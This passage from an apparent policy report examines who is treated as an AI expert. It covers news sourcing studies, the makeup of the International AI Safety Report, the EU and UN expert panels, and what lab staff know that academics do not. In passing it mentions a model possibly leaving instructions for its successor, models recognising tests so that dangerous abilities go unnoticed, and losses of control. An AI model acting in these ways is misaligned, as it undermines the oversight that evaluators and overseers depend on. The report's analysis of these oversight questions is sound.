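The highest figure for industry's share of people quoted comes from the New York Times. Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, analysed a sample of the newspaper's articles from January to March 2024 and found that 67% of the people quoted worked in commercial technology. Academia, government, civil society and all other sectors made up the remaining 33%. Technology workers were 61% of the people mentioned, so when mentioned they were somewhat more likely to be quoted than people from other sectors.

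Barakat does not say how many articles she studied or how she chose them. At least one was hardly about AI. It reported that a judge had dismissed a lawsuit by X, Musk's social network, against a group that researches online hate. The 67% is therefore a rough figure for one newspaper over three months. Her evidence on how reporters introduced people is more useful. Various articles called technology employees "AI experts", while another called a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, an "outside expert". Barakat found that the newspaper typically quoted company insiders as the experts on what a technology could do, and usually presented academics and nonprofit leaders as sceptics. One article attributed warnings to "civil society groups and academics" without naming anyone.

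Reporters probably mean "outside expert" as a recommendation, because it shows that the professor does not work for the company in the story. Barakat hears it as a demotion, because it implies that the real experts are inside. It can be both. Goldman treats an expert's interests as evidence about whether to believe them, so being outside the company is a reason to believe the professor. Collins and Evans judge expertise by experience, and by that test "outside" suggests that the professor has not done the work, which may be unfair to someone who has studied language models for ten years.

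The bigger problem may be identifying a company employee only as an "AI expert." Readers who know that a speaker works for OpenAI can allow for the speaker's interest in OpenAI's success, but "AI expert" alone hides that interest. Calling an expert "outside" can also mislead, because a professor may have a consulting contract or a part-time post at another developer. A reporter who uses the word without asking about such ties implies an independence that nobody has checked.

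### German newspapers after ChatGPT

*Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT?*, a Karlsruhe Institute of Technology study by Lüders, Promies and colleagues, found a much more even split between business and science. It analysed 905 articles about text-generating AI in ten German newspapers and magazines between November 2022 and April 2024. Software extracted people's names, and a coder classified each person quoted directly or indirectly. Of the 1,247 speakers who commented on language models, 375 (30%) came from business and 372 (30%) from science. Politicians and officials made up only 12%, although they are prominent in coverage of other contested sciences such as climate change.

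| Study | Coverage | What the researchers counted | Industry | Academics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brennen and Nielsen | Six UK outlets, eight months, published 2018 | Unique sources | 33% | About 17% |
| Barakat | New York Times, January–March 2024 | People quoted | 67% | Not given separately |
| Lüders and colleagues | Ten German titles, November 2022–April 2024 | Each speaker in each article | 30% | 30% |

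The three industry shares are not directly comparable. The German team counted Musk 33 times and Sam Altman 32 times, once for each article in which they spoke, whereas the British study counted each person once. The large American developers are also domestic companies for the New York Times, which may explain part of its high figure. Every article in the German sample was about language models, so that sample is the closest of the three to the technology that AI safety is mostly about.

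Lüders and colleagues also classified speakers by type of expertise. Drawing on Collins and Evans, they distinguished people who can build AI applications, people who can explain and study the technology, and people who assess its ethical and social consequences. Of the speakers with some expertise, 41% were builders, 25% assessed its consequences and only 20% studied the technology. Scientists were as visible as businesspeople, but they made up about half of those who spoke on consequences, so there were relatively few independent explanations of how the systems work.

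The category of builders is broad, though. The codebook's example is Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who qualifies because he belongs to a company that develops AI. By that rule, an executive who has never trained a model counts as having development expertise, as does an engineer who trains models every day. Another rule excludes whistleblowers who only reveal inside information, on the grounds that nobody could have known to ask them for it. William Saunders, who told senators about weak security at OpenAI, might not count as an expert if a newspaper quoted only that. The two coders also agreed on expert status less often than researchers normally require, and the paper calls its conclusions about expert status tentative.

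### Stories about extinction risk

In April 2023, just after the pause letter, builders made up 35% of the speakers in the German data and ethical assessors 18%, while ordinary users, who had previously dominated the coverage, fell to 15%. Lüders and colleagues suggest that the letter changed the subject from how to use chatbots to whether they were dangerous. The timing fits, but the shift was brief and the month's coverage included only about 130 speakers. If the explanation is right, a safety scare sent reporters most often to the people who make the technology, even though several of the letter's best-known signatories were professors.

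More recent studies have measured the tone and subject of AI news, but not whom journalists quote in stories about extinction. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) sorts articles from several countries by the type of risk they discuss. About a quarter of its American sample comes from Forbes, Fortune and Business Insider, which would probably raise the share of company sources in any count. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) describes an earlier study that measured the volume and sentiment of four narratives in AI news, including existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival) and effective accelerationism (the view that faster AI development is good for the world). The closest match to the question is Horvathova's 2024 master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, a close reading of British articles on existential risk that tries to identify its key proponents.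 This method can show how the selected articles use their sources, but not how common the pattern is.

Two newer studies complicate the older complaint that newspapers repeat company hype. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, found that three leading American dailies were mostly cautious about AI. The tone was more positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own tools, which is the best recent evidence that coverage varies with who is quoted. The choice of speaker may not cause the difference, since reporters are more likely to seek a second opinion on a controversial product. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) found more cautionary storytelling about AI in North America than elsewhere, but much of the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for sentiment, and North American news was more negative on other subjects too.

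A newspaper could quote only AI executives and still frighten its readers, because some of the most alarming statements about AI safety come from the heads of the companies. Dario Amodei, for example, warned senators about biological attacks. A count of industry sources therefore doesn't show how worried the coverage is, or whether anyone independent checked the claims. To find out, someone would have to sample safety stories and record each speaker's job, current and former employers, and how the reporter introduced them. Nobody seems to have published such a study.

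### Why reporters call companies

Companies produce many of the events that reporters cover, such as model releases, test results and security failures, and a fair article about any of these includes the company's account. Companies also employ staff to get reporters' attention. One British technology journalist told the Reuters Institute team about receiving at least one email mentioning AI every day. Some of the journalists denied writing stories from press releases, while others said they did it regularly. Many university press offices can't match the companies' publicity efforts.

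Deadlines also encourage reporters to go back to people who have already given them a clear quotation, because a new source takes time to find and may say nothing usable. One journalist said that broadcasters who find a speaker with "a plausible manner" tend to stick with that person for too long. Some reporters at tabloids and online outlets also had traffic targets, which made familiar topics safer.

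Journalists also copy from one another, which multiplies the effect. A tabloid reporter described rewriting information that someone else had gathered as "bridging the line with stealing", and the researchers note that this practice makes a scholar who appears in one article likely to turn up in others. Goldman's warning about counting heads therefore applies to newspapers. Ten articles quoting Hinton may come from a single interview, and even ten separate interviews would contain one man's opinion.

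Many reporters who cover AI are generalists who can't check technical claims themselves, so they need some visible sign that a source is worth quoting. A job at a famous company is a convenient sign because neither the reporter nor the reader has to understand the person's research to rely on it.

### The former employee as a source

Former employees are useful to reporters because current staff may need permission to speak, and their company's press office has an interest in what they say, while a professor may never have seen the unreleased system in question. The label "former OpenAI researcher" is short, names a company that most readers know, and implies that the speaker has inside knowledge and is now free to talk about it. "Associate professor of computer science who works on reinforcement learning" is longer and means less to most people. The shorter label is convenient for editors,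 whether or not readers find it more convincing.

Journalists have used different credentials to introduce people who warn about advanced AI. In June 2023, Policy Options' *Canada is failing to regulate AI amid fear and hype* introduced Hinton as one of the world's most influential AI scientists and as "the University of Toronto's Geoffrey Hinton", although the news was that he was leaving Google so he could speak out. Leaving made his Google affiliation more newsworthy than it had been while he worked there.

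NDTV Profit's headline about Hinton's warning to Congress in September 2026 called him the "Godfather of AI" and mentioned neither employer. The nickname credits him with the field's foundations but doesn't explain how he knows what the newest systems can do. The Logic introduced Bengio as the 148th most cited academic in the world. His citations come mostly from research on how to build AI, and a citation count doesn't show whether his warnings are sound.

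KSAT's headline about the New York City Council's hearing attributed the former employees' warnings to "AI industry insiders". The description was nearly accurate for Jacob Coxon, who had only just left Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo had left OpenAI in 2024, and the models he had worked around were several generations old by the time he spoke. Both men might have been right, but readers had more reason to ask where Kokotajlo got his information about current systems. Giving the year a source left would take a reporter about four words and would let readers ask that question.

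## Who writes the international reports and sits on official expert panels?

Governments take months to choose an expert panel, while a reporter on deadline picks an expert in minutes. Governments also usually publish the selection rules and the members' names. Panels therefore show more clearly than news stories what officials think qualifies a person to judge AI risk, and whether a job at a frontier developer helps or hurts.

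### How the International AI Safety Report works

The most prominent example is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). It is the second in a series that governments requested at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. It reviews existing research on what general-purpose AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how to manage those risks. It makes no policy recommendations.

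The British government commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair the series. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) introduced him as "a Turing Award-winning AI academic", referring to the most prestigious prize in computer science. The choice mattered because the rules for the first edition, in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), let the chair appoint the writers and senior advisers and decide the scope and final wording.

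For the 2026 edition, 33 people wrote the text and outside specialists commented on early drafts. Three groups then reviewed a combined draft: the senior advisers, an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by governments and international organisations, and representatives of companies and civil society groups. The writers decided which comments to adopt. The panel gave only technical feedback and had no vote on the text.

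Governments have much more control over the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science, than over the Safety Report. As Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) point out in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, governments approve the climate panel's Summary for Policymakers line by line. Under the Safety Report's first-edition rules, a nominee who still disagreed with a near-final draft could ask for a footnote or an entry in an appendix. The Safety Report's arrangement protects its findings from diplomats, but it makes a lot depend on one professor's judgement.

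### The contributors' employers

The Safety Report lists an employer for nearly every contributor. The table groups the report's senior advisers and writers by employer, alongside the 40 members of a separate UN scientific panel on AI that began work in 2026. For panel members with several jobs, the table uses the one that seems to be their main post, based on the UN's short biographies.

| Main employer | Safety Report: senior advisers | Safety Report: writers | UN panel |
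|---|---|---|---|
| University | 17 | 14 | 26 |
| Research institute or public agency | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Nonprofit, think tank or other research group | 4 | 12 | 1 |
| Frontier developer | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Other company | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Other or none listed | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 24 | 33 | 40 |

According to the Safety Report's own list, none of its senior advisers or writers worked for a frontier developer. The senior advisers are mostly well-known professors, such as Stuart Russell and the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. The writers are more mixed, and more than a third came from organisations such as Apollo Research, Epoch AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI. Experience in the AI safety community's own institutions therefore seems to have counted for nearly as much as a university post.

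The contributor list omits past employers. It gives Geoffrey Hinton's affiliation as the University of Toronto and leaves out his years at Google. It also names about 70 informal reviewers without any employers, including Helen Toner and David Evan Harris, who had both testified to the Senate as people with inside experience of technology companies. The first-edition rules call for openness about contributors' interests, but one current affiliation per person discloses little about those interests.

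Governments also mostly avoided company staff when choosing nominees. In July 2025 the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page listed 31 people, most of them officials or researchers at public bodies. China chose Yi Zeng, who spoke at the Security Council in 2023. Japan chose Sony's chief technology officer and Mexico chose the managing director of LobsterTel, but no nominee worked for a frontier developer. The United States, where most frontier developers have their headquarters, had nominated a lawyer from its Commerce Department. By February 2026 it was no longer on the list of 29 participating countries, so it had no nominee on the panel.

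Eighteen companies reviewed the draft of the Safety Report, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, but not xAI. The report's list of reviewers doesn't show what changes any of them asked for. About 30 civil society organisations also reviewed the draft, and at least five of them, including SaferAI and the Alan Turing Institute, employed someone who had helped write it. None of the companies did. Concerns about reviewers with a stake in the text should probably extend to those five organisations, though their stake is in their colleagues' work and not in selling a product.

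### Company evidence in independent reports

Companies' knowledge still reaches the Safety Report through the evidence. Bengio and his co-writers open with seven developments since the previous edition, and three of them are about things that companies did or disclosed:

- Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests before release could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.
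- AI companies' own security analyses indicate that malicious actors, some of them associated with states, use AI tools in cyber operations.
- Twelve companies published or updated documents on how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models.

Seven points are a small sample, and the item about company documents is a fact about companies. The item on cyber operations is different because a company can see how its customers use its models, and outsiders mostly can't. A university researcher who repeats such a claim can qualify it. The writers do this for safety tests, warning that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed. But the writers can't correct for results that a company decided not to publish.

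The first-edition rules allow sources that have not been peer reviewed, provided they are of high quality, because the field moves quickly. Preprints and company reports can therefore both qualify. It is hard to see an alternative while peer review lags so far behind the release of new models.

Tucker and colleagues, at Umeå University in Sweden, criticize the UN panel's first report, from July 2026, for how it handles evidence from developers. The panel warned that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems, but its claims about what AI can do rely heavily on evidence that Tucker and colleagues call "developer-produced and developer-adjacent". This evidence includes benchmark scores and estimates of how quickly the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete is doubling. They object that the panel doesn't explain how it corrects for this. The objection seems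 right for scores that companies report about themselves. It is weaker for "developer-adjacent" evidence, because an outside group that tests a company's model may depend on the company for access without sharing its interest in the result.

Keeping company staff off a panel limits companies' influence over which evidence the authors believe and how they word their conclusions, but it has much less effect on which evidence exists.

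### The EU's independence rule

EU law bars staff of AI companies from the scientific panel of independent experts that advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Article 10 of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) forbids members to be employees of, or have a contract with, any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models during their two-year term. The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) applies the same condition from the time of application. The rule also covers companies that are not frontier developers, such as a start-up that sells AI hiring software.

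The wording leaves some doubt about consultants. The phrase "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity" follows the ban on employment and contracts. It could explain the ban, or it could limit the ban to contracts that could have that effect. On the second reading, a professor who gives one paid talk a year at a company might still qualify.

According to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025), the Commission's October 2024 draft required experts to have no conflict of interest at all, but the final version requires only independence from AI providers. Experts can have other interests, such as a salary from a foundation with strong views on AI risk, but they must declare them. They must also declare relevant circumstances of close relatives, and the Commission has to publish the declaration with the expert's CV. This disclosure rule is much stricter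 than the US House of Representatives' rule for witnesses, which doesn't cover company grants or shares.

Academic credentials are the normal route onto the European Commission's AI Scientific Panel, though not the only one. The Commission's 2025 call for applicants, *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel*, asked for a doctorate or equivalent experience. The Commission appointed 60 members on 1 June 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026) and describes most of them as academics. The chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, is a professor at Cambridge. According to the University of Cambridge, two more members work at his centre there and another two used to.

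Former lab staff can join the panel. Jacob Hilton, who left OpenAI in 2023, is a member. The regulation sets no waiting period after a job at a developer and doesn't explicitly ban holding shares, so a former employee who kept shares would have to declare them as an interest.

The strict rule makes sense given the panel's powers. If a majority of members suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, they can send the AI Office a formal alert. The alert can lead the Commission to demand documents, evaluate the model or impose extra obligations on its developer. A Google employee on the panel could have to vote on an alert about their employer's model or a competitor's, such as OpenAI's. The Safety Report gives its writers no comparable power.

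The EU system gives companies a say as interested parties but reserves the title of independent expert for people who don't work for them. Companies can join the Advisory Forum, which covers standards and the wider implementation of the AI Act and takes members from industry, academia and civil society (The Brussels Times, *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*). In November 2026 the forum elected one co-chair for commercial views and one for non-commercial views (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The commercial co-chair came from Starkdata, a Portuguese analytics company.

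### The UN's disclosure rule

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may be an employee of the UN system. The resolution does not bar employees of the companies whose products the panel assesses, but candidates must disclose all financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and keep doing so if appointed.

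More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel, according to the UN's *FAQ*. Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 40 of them, and the General Assembly approved the list in February 2026 by 117 votes to two. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that the United States and Paraguay voted against it. The US government objected to UN involvement in AI and, according to the Inquirer, to the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members. Ukraine abstained and raised a possible conflict of interest involving Russia's nominee.

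The UN's *Panel Members* page shows that two of the panel's 40 members work for frontier developers. Joëlle Barral leads research and healthcare work at Google DeepMind, and Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta. Others work for Microsoft, Salesforce and the Russian bank Sberbank. Two more work mainly for smaller companies, and at least three of the professors co-founded a firm. OpenAI and Anthropic have nobody on the panel.

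The nationality cap may have kept out more lab staff than concerns about independence did. It allowed two Americans, and both of those chosen are professors. Barral is French and Nickel is German, so neither counted toward that limit.

Guterres called the panel "fully independent" when he announced the names, CTV News reported. That is defensible in the sense that the UN doesn't review or approve the panel's findings and members don't formally represent their employers. But a member employed by Google still has an interest in Google's success.

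Public disclosure could make up for this. The resolution requires donors' contributions to be public but doesn't explicitly require the publication of members' declarations. Tucker and colleagues found no declarations in the panel's first report. The report listed its funders, the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, without giving amounts or conditions. Tucker and colleagues stress that this isn't evidence that anyone has captured the panel. They object that the public has no way to check.

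Ahmed (2026) reports in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the UN acknowledged the conflicts in September 2026. Byline Times, a British newspaper, had investigated the panel's ties to donors who had also financed OpenAI and Anthropic. A ban on company employees, like the EU's, would not by itself have excluded people with such ties, since professors and nonprofit researchers can have them too. Published declarations of interests might have revealed the ties before the newspaper did.

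### The same people on several panels

Bengio chairs the Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, and is a member of the EU panel. He is the only person with a seat on all three, but others are involved in more than one. Three more people who wrote or advised on the Safety Report are on the EU panel, and another six members of the EU panel, including its chair, are among the report's informal reviewers. Two of the report's senior advisers, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are on the UN panel, as is Balaraman Ravindran, India's nominee to the report.

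At least ten of the EU's 60 experts and four of the UN's 40 had some part in the Safety Report. Some overlap is natural when few people have studied a subject, but it means a legislator should learn less from agreement among the three bodies. Goldman's warning about counting heads applies, because people rarely catch mistakes in a text they helped write. The panels also read much of the same published evidence, a lot of it from the same few companies.

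Academic prestige concentrates authority in international reports and expert panels much as it did in the Canadian newspapers that kept returning to Bengio. The British government chose him, his fellow members at the UN elected him, and the Commission appointed him from an open call. These were separate decisions, but his earlier appointments probably contributed to the later ones.

### Government institutes that hire from companies

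Governments have been much more willing to hire former lab staff than to appoint current staff to expert panels. Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, and Japan set one up in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes them as technical government bodies with no regulatory powers that mainly test advanced models for dangerous abilities. By 2024, the British institute had about £100 million and dozens of researchers, while the American one had $10 million and around a dozen staff.

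The clearest example is Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who became head of safety at the American institute. One appointment can't show how common such moves are, but the institutes' work helps explain them. Panels that review research need people who can judge papers, while teams that test unreleased models need people who have done that work, many of whom have worked for frontier developers.

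Part-time panel seats and government jobs also create different conflicts of interest. Panel members normally keep their day jobs, so a Meta researcher who joins the UN panel still works for Meta. A government employee who came from a lab has only the ties that any former employee may keep, and perhaps the prospect of going back.

The institutes' remaining problem is that they depend on companies, and hiring people who never worked for a lab wouldn't change that. An institute without regulatory powers can test a model before release only if the developer cooperates, and a tester who embarrasses a developer may have more trouble getting access to its next model. Araujo and colleagues describe the relationship with industry as productively close, but note that this dependence makes some analysts worry about the institutes' impartiality.

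Britain's institute, now called the AI Security Institute, also supplies nine of the people who run the Safety Report's secretariat. Another five come from Mila, the Quebec institute that Bengio founded. The secretariat is administrative, but under the first-edition rules it also advises the chair on whom to appoint as writers.

### What exclusion costs

The best argument for excluding company staff is that readers can't see how an interest affected a text. In Goldman's example of company-sponsored drug studies, the sponsor's interest could affect the results without anyone lying. If a Google researcher had helped write the Safety Report's chapter on safeguards, and the chapter had praised safeguards that Google uses, nobody outside could have told whether the praise was deserved. Google's competitors, and governments already suspicious of American technology firms, would have had reason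 to doubt it.

The argument for including current lab staff is that they know things nobody has published, such as which tests their company tried and abandoned. Panels that exclude them may spend months working out what one employee could explain in an afternoon.

This argument is weaker than it looks for a panel that reviews published research. An employee generally can't disclose confidential results, even when sitting on a UN panel in a personal capacity. Most of the UN panel's company members also don't seem to work on the systems that worry safety researchers most. Of the five from large companies, only Nickel's biography mentions frontier AI, and Microsoft's Girmaw Abebe Tadesse runs a laboratory in Kenya that applies AI to social problems. The UN seems to have accepted the conflict of interest without getting much inside knowledge. A company's official reviewer may be more useful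 than an employee who attends as an individual, because the company can authorise the reviewer to correct an error with internal data.

The EU has tried to give its expert panel access to AI developers' knowledge without appointing their employees. A panel member can ask the AI Office to demand information from a developer if at least a third of the panel supports the request. The AI Office can refuse if it considers the request unnecessary or a security risk. If it agrees, it shares the answer only with the experts working on that task, who must keep it confidential. Three members can also request a hearing with outside parties, and the Commission must publish the list of participants and the conclusions.

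These powers matter most for the questions the panel discussed at a special meeting on 9 October 2026, including self-improving AI systems and incidents in which people had lost control of models. Companies hold most of the evidence on both. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk. The EU panel loses little by excluding developers' staff if developers answer such questions fully, but if they answer only what they have to, the panel needs to ask good questions, and members who have never worked at a lab may not know what to ask for. Hilton could help them, but he left OpenAI three years before the panel first met.

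## What do lab staff know that academics do not, and the reverse?

The EU bars current lab staff from its expert panel. How much the panel loses depends on how much these people know that nobody outside the labs does. When they resign, they keep their skills but lose the access that gave them some of this knowledge.

### How a lab job produces knowledge

Lab staff can use a model before anyone else. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, note that OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and further development before it released GPT-4 in March 2023. During those months OpenAI's staff could try the model on any problem they liked. A professor who wrote about the limits of language models that winter was describing weaker systems and could not have known which limits no longer applied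 to GPT-4.

The gap between what lab staff and academics know may widen if companies don't release models that can speed up AI research. Of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed, twenty gave a clear view on what companies would do with such a model. Half of them expected companies to keep it internal, and only a fifth expected a public release. The most common reasons for keeping it internal were that a release would help competitors and that scarce computing power would be worth more inside the company. Others thought companies couldn't afford to hide a product from customers and investors.

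Lab staff also work on training runs that universities can't afford. Epoch AI, a research organisation, keeps a hand-picked list of notable models. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), companies produced 87 of the 95 models on the list for 2025, and universities produced one. Staff who work on these runs learn which mixtures of data failed and what a run looks like shortly before it goes wrong. Collins and Evans would call much of this tacit knowledge.

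Developers also publish less and less about how they train models. They withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 models, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose how much data they used for several of their most expensive systems. Groups with less money can still learn a lot about training. Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, got results comparable to xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), because its makers selected and cleaned their data carefully.

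Labs keep some information private, such as failed safety tests, security incidents and records of how customers use their products. When House Democrats asked OpenAI about instructions that a model might have left for its successor, somebody at the company could probably have answered the same day, but nobody in Congress could. Outsiders sometimes get such information later, as Ajeya Cotra did by investigating the attack on Hugging Face.

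Finally, lab staff talk to the people who build the systems. Every current lab researcher in the study by Field and colleagues said that they regularly discussed self-improving AI at work and that their employers encouraged this. An employee in a policy team can pick up interactional expertise this way without training a model. But colleagues pass on rumours and shared assumptions along with results, and a newcomer may not be able to tell them apart.

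### Company and university researchers on automated AI research

In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they had invited to discuss an "intelligence explosion", in which AI develops better AI, which develops better AI still, until the process no longer needs people. They found seven participants through searches of the academic literature, eight through workshops at machine-learning conferences, and ten through recommendations from earlier participants and contacts from the MATS fellowship. Seven of the 25 worked at frontier developers, four had done so in the past, nine were academics, and five worked at other companies or nonprofits.

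Twenty of the 25 lab researchers and academics considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most lab researchers thought that steady improvement of existing methods would be enough to automate AI research, while academics more often saw obstacles that only a conceptual breakthrough could remove. One doctoral student doubted that language models could produce ideas that change a field, partly because nobody can tell in advance which ideas will.

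The views of lab staff and academics overlapped. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a doctoral student, and one lab researcher expected change to be gradual and visible. Participants raised technical doubts about explosive growth in sixteen interviews. Only nine participants were academics, so at least seven of the doubters worked outside academia.

Lab researchers attributed the difference to what they had seen. The clearest explanation came from someone who had left a lab and credited "just having first-person experience of how fast things have gone". This person remembered objections from two and four years earlier that had since turned out to be wrong. Academics could share part of that experience by testing each released model and seeing the old objections fail, but only lab staff could see the next few points on the trend before release. Forecasting records would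 be needed to tell whether that early look leads to better predictions.

Academics described a culture that rewards doubt. A professor said people in universities assume that someone who doesn't criticise an idea doesn't know enough about it. A doctoral student said anyone who raised an intelligence explosion risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Decades of failed promises about AI give academics good reason for caution. But if a subject is embarrassing to discuss, the silence of most professors is poor evidence that they have studied and rejected it. The claim that academics fear losing funding if they raise the subject is weaker, since it came from a lab researcher.

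Lab researchers also admitted that "deep believers" often leave universities to join labs, so their agreement may deserve less weight. Suppose that 20 of 100 doctoral students expect an intelligence explosion, and a lab hires ten of the 20. All ten will believe in it on their first day, before they have seen anything confidential. To separate what people learn at a lab from what they already believed, a researcher would have to interview the same people before and after they joined, but Field and colleagues interviewed everyone only once. The four former lab researchers had mixed views, which may mean that doubters leave, but four people is too few to tell. The more sceptical participants added that labs have a reason to exaggerate, because they answer to investors.

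The study has other limits. The sample was not random, and a search for papers on "intelligence explosion" finds academics who already take the idea seriously enough to write about it, so the gap between lab staff and typical academics could be larger. Five of the nine academics were doctoral students, while everyone from the labs was a research scientist. Field alone developed the categories for analysing the interviews, so a second reader might have sorted the answers differently. For the charts that compare groups, the team used Claude, Anthropic's AI system, to classify each participant's position, and their published example prompt includes the participant's type of organisation. If the prompt identifies a speaker as an academic, Claude may classify an ambiguous answer as scepticism, which would exaggerate the difference the charts are meant to measure.

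### Do credentials in AI count as credentials in AI safety?

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested how well AI researchers knew the basic ideas of AI safety. He emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. About two-thirds of the participants were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked on AI safety.

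Two of the ideas he asked about were instrumental convergence and scalable oversight. Instrumental convergence is the tendency of intelligent systems with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as self-preservation. Scalable oversight means methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than the people supervising them. Field found that 63% of respondents were unfamiliar with the first, meaning that they had never heard of it or had only heard of it, and 58% were unfamiliar with the second. Among academics the figures were 70% and 63%. (The abstract gives the share who had heard of instrumental convergence as 21%, but in the results this is the share who knew it fairly well or better.)

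Many respondents were also unfamiliar with specialised machine learning terms, including 41% who didn't know of Markov random fields, a type of statistical model. And 51% agreed that advanced AI systems would develop drives for self-preservation and control, so some respondents accepted the idea without knowing its name. Still, the survey shows that a legislator can't assume a professor who has published many machine learning papers has studied the arguments about losing control of AI.

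In Field's survey, a job in industry was no better a credential than one in academia. Field asked respondents to rate, from 1 to 5, their agreement that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI. Industry staff averaged 3.57, academics 3.27 and safety researchers 1.57, so the main divide was between safety specialists and everyone else. However, the industry group could include engineers at any company that uses machine learning, so we can infer little from it about staff at OpenAI or Anthropic.

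Field suspects that many experts are sceptical because they don't know the safety literature. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think the risks were overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23, explaining about 5% of the variation). People may also read about AI risk because they already worry about it. Field gave each respondent one of four short passages about technology and its risks, chosen at random, and their opinions barely changed. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, but the result doesn't support his explanation.

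*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler et al., 2023) surveyed 51 experts in April and May 2023, asking them to rate 50 safety practices from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Lab staff averaged 1.54 and academics 1.16. Some of the practices came from what labs already did or planned, so lab staff were partly endorsing their own employers' policies. The difference between the two averages was statistically significant only when all the ratings were pooled, which counts each person up to 50 times, and no single practice showed a significant difference.

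### Where AI researchers work and publish

Universities still produce most AI papers, although companies build nearly all the leading models. The table combines the Stanford figures with those from *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (Maganur and Kejriwal, 2026), a study of AI preprints, which are papers that researchers post online before peer review.

| Output | Universities | Companies | Joint university–company | Other |
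|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models, 2025 | 1% | 92% | 5% | 2% |
| AI preprints, 2025 | about 64% | about 9% | about 28% | not counted |
| AI publications, 2024 | 68% | 11% | not separated | 20% |

The preprint row is partly an estimate. Maganur and Kejriwal used a language model to classify 44,832 preprints and could not place 16,462 of them. They checked 50 of the unplaced papers by hand and found that 62% came from universities and 30% were joint work. The table assumes the same proportions for the rest.

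Stanford HAI counted 19 industry papers among the 100 most cited AI publications of 2022, but only six for 2024. The six apparently exclude joint papers, since Google alone contributed to seven of the 100. The 2024 figure may also change as citations build up. The decline is consistent with companies publishing less of what they learn. If that is the reason, professors now need a job or a contact at a lab to learn things they could once have read in papers.

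The evidence on where people move is more mixed. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) repeats an older estimate that 70% of new AI doctorates go straight into industry. But according to Business Data Solutions' *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), a summary of the Stanford report, new AI doctorates in the United States and Canada rose by 22% between 2022 and 2024, and the new graduates took jobs in academia. The summary calls this a notable reversal but doesn't give the shares. For people already in research posts, *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) cites a study in which 25% of AI researchers at five top institutions moved to industry, but the figure doesn't show how many were professors.

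Some professors work for a university and a developer at the same time, as LeCun did. This arrangement, known as dual affiliation, is uncommon across academic disciplines as a whole. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) cites a 2021 study in which fewer than 5% of authors listed both a university and a company. Dual affiliation is probably more common among famous AI researchers, since about one in six of the highly cited scholars in the Reuters Institute's sample had some kind of industry affiliation.

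A professor with a dual affiliation has a conflict of interest by definition, whether or not they ever act on it. Looser financial ties are widespread even among people who study AI's effects on society. The paper on Big Tech funding cites a finding that 59% of articles on the ethical and social implications of AI in top journals had at least one author with financial ties to a large technology company.

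The share of authors with such ties may be lower than 59%. In a neighbouring field, *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found links to industry in half of the papers but among only 21% of the authors. A minority of well-connected researchers can appear on many papers, so a legislator looking for an independent academic has more to choose from than the share of papers suggests.

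### What academics may know better

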